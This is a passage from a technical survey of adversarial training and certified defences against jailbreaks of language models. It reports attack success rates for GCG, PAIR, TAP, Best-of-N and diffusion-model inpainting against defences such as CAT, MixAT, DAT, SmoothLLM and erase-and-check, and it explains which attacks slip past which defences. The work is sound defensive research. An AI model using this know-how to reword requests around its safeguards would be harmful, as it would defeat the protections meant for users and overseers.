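The hope is that later layers represent more abstract features of a request, so that a small perturbation there can stand for many different wordings. For instance, a perturbation might weaken the harmfulness signal without the attacker having to find text that does so. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers spread through the network, each with its own limit on the size of δ, because this usually worked better than perturbing one. They changed only the activations at the request's tokens, not the answer's.

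On Llama-3-8B they combined latent and embedding perturbations with refusal training, which uses the same toward and away losses on unperturbed requests. Attack success rates were as follows:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With both kinds of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many example answers plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

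Refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement, except against PAIR, where it made the model slightly more vulnerable. Adding the perturbations removed much of the remaining vulnerability. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The experiment can't show how much the latent perturbations contribute, because the researchers didn't train a Llama-3 model with only embedding perturbations. They also found prompts by hand that still jailbroke the trained model.

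On Llama-2-7B, the combined continuous method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

### A theory of why it helps

Users enter text, not embeddings, so it is not obvious why training on perturbed embeddings should protect a model against text attacks. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) explain this mathematically for a much simpler model.

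In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In Fu and Wang's version, the prompt has N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a query x_q. Each xᵢ is a vector, and yᵢ is the number wᵀxᵢ, where w is a hidden weight vector. Every prompt has a new w, and the model has to predict wᵀx_q from the examples. The model is a linear transformer, which has one attention layer without the usual non-linear step. An embedding matrix W first turns each xᵢ into Wxᵢ.

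Training perturbs the embeddings, replacing Wxᵢ with Wxᵢ + δᵢ, where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε. The test attack instead changes the inputs themselves. It moves each of the last M examples by up to ρ, which stands in for an adversarial suffix. Fu and Wang replace the training loss with an upper bound that they can minimise exactly, and prove that the trained model's error R under the test attack satisfies

R ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

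The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how strongly W stretches vectors in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. The bound increases with the suffix length M and the size of the changes ρ, and decreases with the training radius ε.

The exact solution helps explain this. In it, the model adds ε² to the diagonal of a matrix before inverting it, as in ridge regression, a standard way to keep estimates stable. The larger ε is, the less the prediction depends on any single example, so an attacker gains less by altering some of them. In this linear model, moving an input by ρ moves its embedding by at most ρ times the largest singular value, so a large enough ball in embedding space contains every attack on the input.

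The theory's inputs are vectors that an attacker can move by any small amount, but real prompts are made of discrete tokens, and swapping one can move its embedding a long way. The theory also doesn't model refusals, harmful answers or rewordings, since its attacker only tries to make a numerical prediction less accurate. The proof assumes a particular starting point for training and a single linear layer. Even in this simplified model, the bound is only an upper limit on the error. Its last term does not shrink as ε grows, and the singular values come from training and may change with ε.

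Tests on real models have not settled whether a larger radius helps them. Fu and Wang kept the radius ε at 0.05 in all their experiments. Xhonneux and colleagues varied it on Gemma, but their main text reports that a larger radius made the model more robust and less useful, while their appendix reports the reverse.

### ER-CAT

Fu and Wang also used their bound to change the training. The bound is lowest when no singular value of W is very large and none is very small. Their method, ER-CAT (embedding-regularised CAT), therefore adds a penalty for singular values that differ from their mean:

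L_ER-CAT = L_CAT + β · Σ (σᵢ − σ̄)²

The comparison of ER-CAT with CAT used six models and 100 harmful requests, with five tries per attack prompt. Each cell gives the percentages for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT, in that order. The win rate is the share of ordinary questions on which a judge model preferred the tested model's answer to an older OpenAI model's, after a correction for length.

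| Model | GCG | PAIR | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
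| Gemma-2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT offers a better balance of robustness and usefulness than CAT. The Llama-2 results support this, since ER-CAT made the model clearly harder to attack with almost no further loss of quality. Vicuna kept far more of its quality with ER-CAT, but PAIR succeeded twice as often against it. Llama-3.1 lost another 16 points of its win rate and gained very little robustness. Averaged over the six models, PAIR's success rate is practically the same for both methods. Both also lower the average win rate considerably, from 83% for the original models to 47% with CAT and about 50% with ER-CAT.

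It is also unclear whether the penalty caused the differences. ER-CAT gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, while CAT gave it 0.5, and a lower weight alone could preserve more of a model's quality. When Fu and Wang varied the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1.0 on two models, the results showed no clear trend. They suspect that their optimiser, which rescales gradients, cancelled much of the effect.

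### Training on short suffixes

Fu and colleagues (2025) had earlier used the same kind of simplified model to study training on suffixes instead of embeddings. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, training on suffixes of length proportional to √M is enough to resist suffixes of length M, so doubling the training length quadruples the length that the model can resist.

If this holds for real models, developers can train on short suffixes, which have far fewer combinations to search. But the result concerns only suffix length, so a model that resists long suffixes may still answer a reworded request.

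## Why does robustness to continuous perturbations not cover text edits?

Training a model against perturbed embeddings protects it well against some text attacks and very little against others. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of training (CAT) to Llama3-8B and attacked the model on the 100 harmful behaviours of JailbreakBench. After training, GCG suffixes succeeded in 4% of cases, down from 39%, while natural-sounding prompts sampled from a diffusion language model succeeded in 88%, down from 98%.

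A diffusion language model starts from masked tokens and fills them in over several rounds, whereas an ordinary model writes from left to right. The diffusion model learns how likely a prompt and an answer are to occur together, so an attacker can fix the answer and have the model fill in a prompt that might have led to it. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) introduced this attack, called inpainting. The attacker can generate the prompts without access to the target model.

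### What CAT stops and what it lets through

Hu and colleagues used a set of 1,024 diffusion prompts and counted a behaviour as broken if any prompt for it worked, so the 88% does not mean that a typical prompt breaks the model. If each prompt independently had a 0.2% chance of working, at least one of the 1,024 would work in 87% of cases.

But many tries alone did not break the CAT-trained model. The researchers also sampled 1,000 answers to each plain request and ran Best-of-N with 1,000 randomly altered versions of each request. Neither attack ever succeeded, although Best-of-N had succeeded on 99% of behaviours with the original model.

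*MIXAT* compares more kinds of attack, on 40 HarmBench requests. These are the attack success rates for Llama3-8B:

| Attack | What happens to the request | No defence | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gains a computed suffix | 47.5% | 7.5% |
| AutoDAN | Goes unchanged into an evolved template | 22.5% | 0% |
| Human jailbreaks | Goes unchanged into a template that people wrote | 82.5% | 5% |
| PAP | Another model rewords it with a persuasion strategy | 45% | 30% |
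| TAP | Another model rewords it repeatedly, exploring several branches | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| PAIR | Another model rewords it repeatedly | 67.5% | 70% |
| Worst-case ASR | | 90% | 82.5% |

CAT stopped nearly every attack that adds text around an unchanged request, but it gave no protection against TAP or PAIR, which reword the request itself. In all six models that the researchers tested with CAT, from the Zephyr, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, every rewording attack succeeded more often than any attack that kept the wording. Best-of-N also fits this pattern, since it garbles letters and capitals but leaves the original words recognisable.

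The attacks involve chance, so the individual numbers are less reliable than the pattern. In three runs against the same CAT-trained Zephyr model, PAIR's success rate was 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%, and the worst-case ASR was 70%, 40% and 55%. Xhonneux and colleagues originally reported 10% for PAIR on Zephyr, which is within the range of the three PAIR results.

PAIR also succeeded much less often in the tests of Hu and colleagues, on 13% of behaviours against CAT-trained Llama3-8B. It had 20 attempts per behaviour there and 60 in *MIXAT*, and the training settings, requests and judge also differed. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries to reword the request.

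### Is the ball too small?

One explanation is geometric. Xhonneux and colleagues allowed each embedding to move by 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length, depending on the model. Take two token embeddings a and b of length 1, with an angle of 60 degrees between them. The distance between them is

‖a − b‖ = √(2 − 2 cos 60°) = 1

That is 20 times a radius of 0.05. A second token would fall inside a ball of that size only if its embedding pointed within about 3 degrees of the first. Real embeddings vary in length and angle, but the ball around a request contains no other text unless two tokens are near duplicates.

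A continuous perturbation adds no tokens, so a 20-token request remains a sequence of 20 vectors. The perturbation set therefore cannot include the same request inside a 200-token template, however large the radius.

The geometry shows why CAT can't guarantee robustness to text edits, but it wrongly predicts that CAT would fail against suffixes and templates. These attacks add tokens, so CAT's training never included them, yet CAT stops most of them. Its protection evidently extends beyond the ball. Perhaps suffixes and perturbations work in a similar way inside the network, for instance by weakening the refusal direction, so that training against perturbations also blocks suffixes. Neither study tested this.

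Hu and colleagues provide a second reason to doubt the geometric explanation, because they removed the limit on perturbation size. They describe the radius as infinite, and their appendix lists it as 10⁷ for both their own method and the CAT baseline. Every text with the same number of tokens as the request therefore lies inside the perturbation set, but inpainting still broke the CAT model in 88% of cases.

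So the size of the ball can't be the whole explanation. Even with an unlimited set, the model trains only on the inputs that the attack reaches in 20 gradient steps from each training prompt. A past-tense version of a request may be in the set without any attack coming near it.

### Coverage of the range of prompts

Hu and colleagues explain the gap by separating two errors. Let ℓ be the worst loss that a perturbation can cause around a prompt x with answer y:

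ℓ(x, y; θ) = max over δ of L(p_θ(y | x + δ))

Developers want this loss to be low on average over q, the distribution of prompts and answers that could actually occur. Training can only average over a finite dataset D:

- **Population robust risk:** R_pop(θ) = E[ ℓ(x, y; θ) ], with (x, y) drawn from q.
- **Empirical robust risk:** R_emp(θ) = E[ ℓ(x, y; θ) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

The optimisation error arises when the attack misses the worst perturbation around a training prompt. Better attacks or more steps reduce it. The approximation error is the difference between the two risks, and it arises because D contains only a few of the ways people could phrase a request. More attack steps don't reduce this error, because every attack still starts from the same prompts. Suppose each request in D is phrased as a short command. CAT then makes the model robust around those commands, but the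 same request phrased as a question about history is a different starting point.

To say which prompts training misses, the researchers distinguish *data-specific* from *model-specific* prompts. Let q̃(x) be the probability of prompt x among all the prompts in q that come with a harmful answer, and let p̃_θ(x) be the corresponding probability under one particular model. A data-specific prompt has a high q̃(x). Different models should share a weakness to it, because they learn from much the same text. A model-specific prompt has

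q̃(x) < p̃_θ(x)

so it works on one model although such prompts seldom lead to harmful answers in general. It usually fails on other models. A GCG suffix is a typical example.

Transfer experiments support the distinction. When Hu and colleagues developed attacks on Llama3-8B and replayed them on five other models, the diffusion prompts worked far more often than GCG's or Best-of-N's. *MIXAT* gives more direct evidence about CAT. TAP prompts written against a CAT-trained Zephyr succeeded on 47.5% of requests to a CAT-trained Llama3-8B, nearly as many as TAP prompts written for that Llama model (50%). GCG suffixes computed on the same Zephyr model never worked on the CAT-trained Llama. The Zephyr TAP prompts succeeded on only 22.5% of requests to the Llama model without CAT, which suggests that CAT leaves different models with similar weaknesses, as one would expect if both had trained on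 the same narrow set of wordings.

Perturbed embeddings are even more specific to one model than suffixes are. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) optimised a sequence of 80 vectors to make one model comply with harmful requests, then placed the same vectors before requests to other models with embeddings of the same length. The vectors failed to work on the other models, whereas attacks in text did transfer. CAT therefore trains a model against attacks peculiar to that model, whilst natural rewordings exploit weaknesses that many models share.

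However, nobody can compute q̃, so researchers call a prompt data-specific largely because it transfers, and the label therefore can't explain why it transfers. Some attacks also fall between the two categories, such as PAIR, which produces ordinary language but adapts it to the target model's replies. A stronger test of the coverage explanation is to train on a wider range of wordings and see whether the gap closes, as the methods MixAT and DAT do.

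### Perturbations that no text can reproduce

The mismatch also exists in the other direction, because an attack on embeddings often stops working when the attacker converts it to text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, optimised a single vector that prevents a reasoning model from finishing its answer. With the vector placed before the problem, an 8-billion-parameter model ran into its length limit on all of 50 school mathematics problems, compared with 2% normally. To turn the vector v into text, they picked the token whose embedding was nearest:

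t* = the token t in V that minimises ‖v − E(t)‖₂

This step is called projection. It undid the attack, and the attack's loss returned to about its level before the optimisation.

They tried to make the vector more tolerant by adding random noise while they optimised it. The optimisation still worked with a noise level of 0.2, ten times the typical spread of the values in the model's embeddings, but the projected token was as useless as before. Projecting every 300 steps during the optimisation didn't help either, because the loss jumped each time and the jumps did not shrink. The researchers conclude that the nearest token is usually further away than the vector can move without losing its effect. They were trying to induce endless reasoning rather than harmful answers, but the same problem arises with jailbreaks. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), projecting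 the perturbed embeddings back to tokens gave exactly the original request on every model.

A vector can also have the effect of an instruction without resembling its words. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) replaces a readable system prompt with optimised vectors meant to have the same effect. Projecting those vectors to the nearest tokens recovered little more of the original prompt than a random baseline.

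*Steerable by Design* (2026) shows that some of these attacks depend on vectors that no text can produce. The attacks targeted a language model whose output developers can steer towards chosen concepts. Freely optimised vectors left only 28% of the steering in place. An attack restricted to weighted averages of real tokens' vectors removed little of the steering, and it removed none once each average was replaced with its most heavily weighted token. The model unusually has 15 vectors per token, so the result may not apply in the same way to ordinary models.

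Researchers who attack embeddings without limits have more power than a user does. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), attacks using a few unrestricted vectors almost always succeeded. The researchers called this power unrealistic for an attacker, and also tested vectors that they regularly shrank to the length of an average embedding.

### MixAT: perturbing reworded requests

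MixAT, the method that *MIXAT* proposes, first rewords a request and then perturbs the embeddings of the new version. With R(x) for the set of rewordings, its perturbation set is

S(x) = { E(x′) + δ : x′ ∈ R(x), ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }

The rewordings come from PAP, in which a language model rewrites the request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. Half of the training batches start from rewordings and half from plain requests. The loss has the same away, toward and utility terms as CAT's loss. Since PAP needs no search, generating the rewordings costs less than a dollar per training run.

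The researchers compared MixAT with training on rewordings alone and with DualAT, which trains on rewordings and on perturbed plain requests but never perturbs a rewording. They also tried adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of MixAT's training examples. The table gives the worst-case ASR and then the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. The requests come from XSTest, which was designed to detect over-refusal.

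| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 98.8% | 90% / 98.0% |
| CAT | 67.5% / 50.0% | 82.5% / 48.4% |
| Rewordings only | 77.5% / 94.0% | 70% / 84.4% |
| DualAT | 22.5% / 47.2% | 37.5% / 32.8% |
| MixAT | 15% / 74.0% | 25% / 40.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 7.5% / 56.4% | 15% / 47.6% |

Training on rewordings alone left the opposite weaknesses to CAT. PAP, the rewording method used in training, succeeded on only 2.5% of requests, but GCG still succeeded on more than half, and human-written templates succeeded on 57.5% for Zephyr and 40% for Llama. MixAT, which combines rewordings with continuous perturbations, largely fixed both problems, as one would expect if optimisation and coverage are separate sources of error. It also protected against PAIR, a rewording method not used in training. PAIR's success rate on Llama was 70% with CAT and 2.5% with MixAT.

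Using rewordings in a small share of batches gave most of the gain. On Zephyr, the worst-case ASR fell from 75% with no rewordings to 22.5% when a tenth of the batches used them. Larger shares gave an ASR between 5% and 20%, with no clear trend. Updating the attacks as the model changed mattered more. When the researchers computed all the attacks in advance on the original model, the worst-case ASR rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to over 50% on Llama.

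MixAT makes models refuse too many harmless requests. The Llama version answered only 40% of the XSTest requests, compared with 98% before training, though it answered 85% of a set of simpler harmless commands. The amount of over-refusal varies with the random seed. Three Zephyr training runs with different seeds had the same worst-case ASR of 12.5%, but the models answered between 62.8% and 88.4% of the XSTest requests. A developer could therefore train several times and keep the least restrictive model. This is harder with the GCG variant, which takes nearly eight times as long to train.

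*MIXAT* summarises its results as a worst-case ASR below 20%, compared with over 50% for earlier defences. With the plain method, ASR was below 20% on four of the six models, but it was 25% on Llama3-8B and 52.5% on Mistral-7B.

The figures also depend on which attacks the researchers included. Hu and colleagues tested the published GCG variants of MixAT and found worst-case attack success rates of 77% for Llama3-8B and 75% for Qwen2.5-14B, where *MIXAT* had reported 15% and 5%. The two studies used different judges and requests, but inpainting accounts for nearly all of the increase, since no other attack succeeded in more than 5% of cases. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* reports that inpainting broke a MixAT-trained Llama3-8B in 88% of cases, while five other attacks each succeeded in at most 2%.

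Hu and colleagues suspect that MixAT fails against inpainting because it trains on model-specific attacks such as GCG. But MixAT also trains on PAP rewordings, which are natural language and don't require optimisation against any model, so this is at most part of the reason. PAP's 40 persuasion strategies may still cover only a small part of the ways to word a request.

### DAT: training on sampled prompts

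Hu and colleagues try to cover more of them with distributional adversarial training (DAT), which uses a diffusion model to generate the training prompts:

1. Take a harmful answer for each of 100 HarmBench training behaviours.
2. Sample 1,000 prompts for each answer with LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion language model.
3. Give the prompts to the model that needs protection, have a judge score its replies, and keep the 16 prompts per behaviour that drew the most harmful ones.
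4. Apply CAT to the resulting 1,600 prompts.

The training minimises

L_DAT = E[ max over δ of L_adv(x + δ) ] + λ · L_KL

where the average runs over the harmful answers y and their sampled prompts x. L_adv combines CAT's away and toward terms, and L_KL is

E[ D_KL( p_θ₀(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x) ) ], averaged over ordinary requests.

L_KL replaces the usual utility loss and penalises the model for answering ordinary requests differently from its original version θ₀. Increasing λ makes the model more willing to answer but somewhat less robust.

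The table shows attack success rates and, in the last column, the share of XSTest requests answered. "Diffusion prompts only" means training on the sampled prompts without perturbing them.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Worst case | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, none | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
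| Llama3-8B, MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Llama3-8B, diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Llama3-8B, DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 92% | 45% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

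The ablation on Llama supports the idea of two separate errors. CAT alone and the diffusion prompts alone each left a worst-case ASR of 88%, but against different attacks. DAT, which uses both, lowered it to 36%. It answered as many XSTest requests as CAT, so the gain did not come from refusing more. On Qwen, DAT answered 8 points fewer than CAT, so more refusals may account for some of the gain. The Qwen model also lost 4.6 points on a test of easy science questions. The XSTest shares are not comparable with those in *MIXAT*, where the same Llama model without a defence scored 98% rather than 66%.

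Training on more prompts per behaviour made Llama more robust to inpainting. As the number rose from 1 to 16, the attack's success rate fell from 54% to 22%, while the share of XSTest requests answered stayed around 40%. The choice of prompts also mattered. Inpainting succeeded 61% of the time, rather than 22%, when the model was trained on the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective, with compliance held equal. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that training needs data-specific prompts. But they ranked the prompts by their effectiveness against the model being trained, so the result may show only that a model learns little from attacks that would have failed anyway.

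They also prove a bound on the error that comes from replacing real prompts with generated ones. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

| R_pop(θ) − R_diff(θ) | ≤ 2Md

R_diff is the risk averaged over the diffusion model's prompts. The number d measures how much these prompts differ on average from the real prompts for the same harmful answer. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Two averages of such a loss can never differ by more than 2M, so the bound is useful only when d is small. Nobody can measure d, because the true distribution q is unknown. The bound also applies only to unselected samples, while DAT trains on the 16 best prompts out of 1,000.

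The most serious limit on these results is that DAT trains on output from the same kind of generator that produces the strongest attack in the test. The test used behaviours from a different benchmark, so the model can't simply have memorised the prompts. But it may have learned to recognise diffusion models' writing style, which would lower inpainting's success rate without protecting the model against rewordings from other sources.

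PAIR, the only other rewording attack in the test, succeeded less often after DAT than after CAT (8% versus 13% on Llama, and 0% versus 14% on Qwen). This is some independent evidence of broader protection, although PAIR had only 20 attempts per behaviour. Hu and colleagues give past-tense and translated requests as examples of what adversarial training misses, but they did not test DAT on either, and they did not adapt the inpainting attack to DAT. The worst-case rates of 36% and 18% are therefore lower bounds on what a determined attacker could achieve.

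### What a continuous test allows one to infer

Let T be the text edits that an attacker might make and C the continuous perturbations in a test. If C contains all of T, then

max over T of L ≤ max over C of L

and a model that withstands everything in C also withstands everything in T. With a small ball the condition fails, because the ball usually contains no text except the original request. With an unlimited radius, C contains every text of the same length, but Xhonneux and colleagues found that their continuous attack broke every model once they removed the limit. The models therefore had no robustness over that larger set that could carry over to text. A gradient attack also reports only the worst perturbation it happened to find, which may be far below the true maximum over C.

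A low success rate for a continuous attack thus shows that one search failed, from certain prompts and within a certain radius. It can also help predict resistance to suffixes, since the two were closely correlated among the Gemma models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained. It predicts resistance to rewordings poorly, because CAT-trained models resist suffixes well but rewordings badly. A developer who wants to know whether a model resists rewordings has to test them, preferably with prompts from a source not used in training.

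Continuous training has so far shown less benefit against prompt injection. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tried six variants and measured attack success rates of 2.2% to 7.0%, compared with 1.8% for training on fixed injections written as text.

A high success rate for a continuous attack matters most for open models. It doesn't show that a user of a chat service could type something with the same effect. A failed projection rules out only the tokens nearest to the perturbed vectors, so a differently worded prompt may still get the same harmful answer.

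## Can robustness to text edits be proved?

An attack test covers only the attacks that somebody ran. A *certificate* is a proof that no change within a stated set alters the outcome, so it also covers attacks in that set that nobody has invented yet. Researchers can certify image classifiers by adding random noise to the input, and several groups have adapted the method to text. So far, these text certificates cover only edits much smaller than a typical jailbreak template or rewording.

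### Randomised smoothing for images

The standard method comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They turn any classifier F into a smoothed classifier G, which returns the class that F chooses most often when the image carries random noise:

G(x) = the class c that maximises P[F(x + δ) = c], with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

In practice, a program classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a majority vote. Let p_A be a lower bound on the winning class's share of the votes and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's share. G then gives the same answer for every image within the Euclidean distance

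r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby images are nearly the same collection of images, so the two votes can't differ much. It needs no knowledge of how F works inside.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% against all perturbations shorter than 0.5. Changing a single colour value of one pixel by half its range is a perturbation of length 0.5.

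### Distance between texts

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise is not defined for tokens, because adding a small number to a token does not give another token. For text, the noise has to consist of edits, such as random deletions or replacements, and the radius is then a number of edits. The *edit distance* between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other.

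*RS-Del* (2023) certifies classifiers of sequences by deleting tokens at random. The usual image proof was impractical because the set of texts within a given edit distance has such a complicated shape. For insertions, though, a short argument shows how deletion helps. Suppose a program deletes each token with probability p, and an attacker has inserted r tokens into a harmful prompt x to make x′. With probability pʳ, the deletions remove all the inserted tokens, and what remains is a randomly shortened copy of x. If g is the share of shortened copies that a detector flags as harmful, then

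g(x′) ≥ pʳ · g(x)

Suppose the detector flags 98% of the shortened copies of x, and the vote requires at least half to be flagged. With p = 0.9, the certificate covers six inserted tokens, since 0.9⁶ × 0.98 is about 0.52. But the detector has to recognise a harmful request from about a tenth of its tokens. To cover a 200-token template, the program would have to delete about 99.7% of tokens, usually leaving nothing or a single word.

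*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) derives certificates of robustness to insertions, deletions and replacements, but in its experiments they were effective only for insertions.

### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, applied the idea of a vote to jailbreaks. They had noticed that computed suffixes are fragile. GCG suffixes succeeded in 98% of cases on Vicuna, but in under 1% after some kinds of random change to 10% of their characters. SmoothLLM uses this as follows:

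1. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes q% of the characters in each.
2. It runs the model on every copy, and a judge decides which replies are jailbroken.
3. It takes a majority vote and returns one of the replies that agree with the result.

The guarantee assumes that the suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters change. Let a be the probability that this happens in one copy. The defence then succeeds with probability

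Σ C(N, t) · aᵗ · (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N

The average attacked prompt for Llama-2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. If k is 8 and the program changes 10% of the characters, a is about 0.78, and a vote over ten copies raises the defence's probability of success to 99%. If the program changes only 5%, each copy has eight changes. All eight would have to fall in the suffix, which happens less than 1% of the time, so the defence almost always fails.

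The guarantee therefore depends on k, a property of the attack that the defender can't know in advance. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) adds that a sharp threshold rarely exists, because an attack's success declines gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption of a sharp threshold with a probabilistic one, which allows a small chance ε that the attack still succeeds beyond k changes. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of such defences, notes that if an attack isn't concentrated in a fragile suffix, the certificate doesn't apply and the defence is only as robust as the underlying model.

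SmoothLLM halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack that rewords requests, on Vicuna and GPT-4, but no proof supports this result. SmoothLLM also made models less useful. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed in each copy, Llama-2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

Even for suffixes, the measured protection depends on the attack. Robey and colleagues found that adapting the GCG attack to SmoothLLM made the attack no stronger, and reported success rates below 1%. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues used a stronger suffix search that attacks the model and its defence as one system. It succeeded on 32% to 38% of 50 requests against SmoothLLM, and on nearly all of them against defences without randomness. They think SmoothLLM's true robustness is lower still,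 because randomness can keep the search from finding suffixes that would succeed.

Later methods altered the prompt in other ways. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) takes a vote across rewrites that keep the prompt's meaning, which should work better against reworded attacks than random character changes do. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general, but its guarantee is again a probability that depends on how often a single altered copy of the prompt defeats the attack.

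### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, limit how many tokens the attacker may add but make no assumption about fragility. Their procedure, erase-and-check, erases up to d tokens from the prompt in every way that might be needed to remove the attacker's tokens. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened copy, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

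If an attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful request P, one of the shortened copies is P itself. A filter that recognises P will therefore catch the attack, whatever the added tokens are. The cost depends on where they may go. These are the numbers of filter checks for a 60-token prompt:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
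| In one block anywhere | 178 | 1,011 |
| Scattered anywhere | 36,051 | about 8 × 10¹⁵ |

For three scattered tokens in a 60-token prompt, the procedure checks the full prompt and every version with one, two or three tokens erased, a total of 36,051 checks. Kumar and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small classifier, as the filter. Each prompt took 0.3 seconds for blocks of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds for six scattered tokens.

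With H for the filter and EC for the whole procedure, where 1 means "harmful", the suffix guarantee is

E[EC(P ⊕ s)] ≥ E[H(P)], for every suffix s of at most d tokens

where E averages over harmful requests. The certified detection rate under attack is thus simply the filter's accuracy on the same requests without an attack. It was 92% for a filter based on Llama 2, on 520 requests from AdvBench, and 100% for DistilBERT on 120 requests from the same collection that it had not seen in training.

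The guarantee also doesn't cover harmful prompts that the filter misses. A translated or past-tense version of a request is a different P, and the certificate doesn't cover it if the filter fails to detect it. Erasing tokens doesn't help, because no shortened copy contains the original wording.

A filter that flagged every prompt would have a perfect certificate, so a filter's errors on safe prompts matter too. When checking for suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the procedure accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. More checks create more chances of a false alarm, and Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the procedure checked for insertions than when it checked for suffixes. DistilBERT still accepted 99.2% of safe prompts when the procedure checked for six scattered tokens, probably because its training included shortened safe prompts.

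The proof doesn't cover attacks that make a safe prompt look harmful. Kumar and colleagues consider such attacks pointless, since users gain nothing by having their own requests rejected. That is reasonable for jailbreaks, but in a prompt injection a third party might want an assistant to reject a document.

### Certified radii in 2025 and 2026

Chen and colleagues computed certificates for safety detectors that see randomly altered prompts. Let p(z | x) be the probability that the noise turns prompt x into text z, and let the detector flag a share g(x) of these texts. To find the lowest possible share for an attacked prompt x′, they assume the least favourable detector that still fits the measured g(x):

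1. Each text z has a weight p(z | x) and a value p(z | x′).
2. The least favourable detector flags the texts with the lowest value per unit of weight, until their weights add up to g(x).
3. The total value of these texts is the lowest possible g(x′). If it is at least the threshold τ for calling a prompt harmful, the certificate holds.

This is the fractional knapsack problem, which a program can solve exactly by sorting. With noise that replaces tokens at random, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 on AdvBench, which means it withstands about two replaced tokens anywhere in the prompt. When the attacker could change only a padded region reserved for a suffix, a detector based on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41. Lowering the threshold τ gives larger radii but more false alarms. If τ is higher than g(x), there is no certificate, because even the unaltered prompt fails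 the condition.

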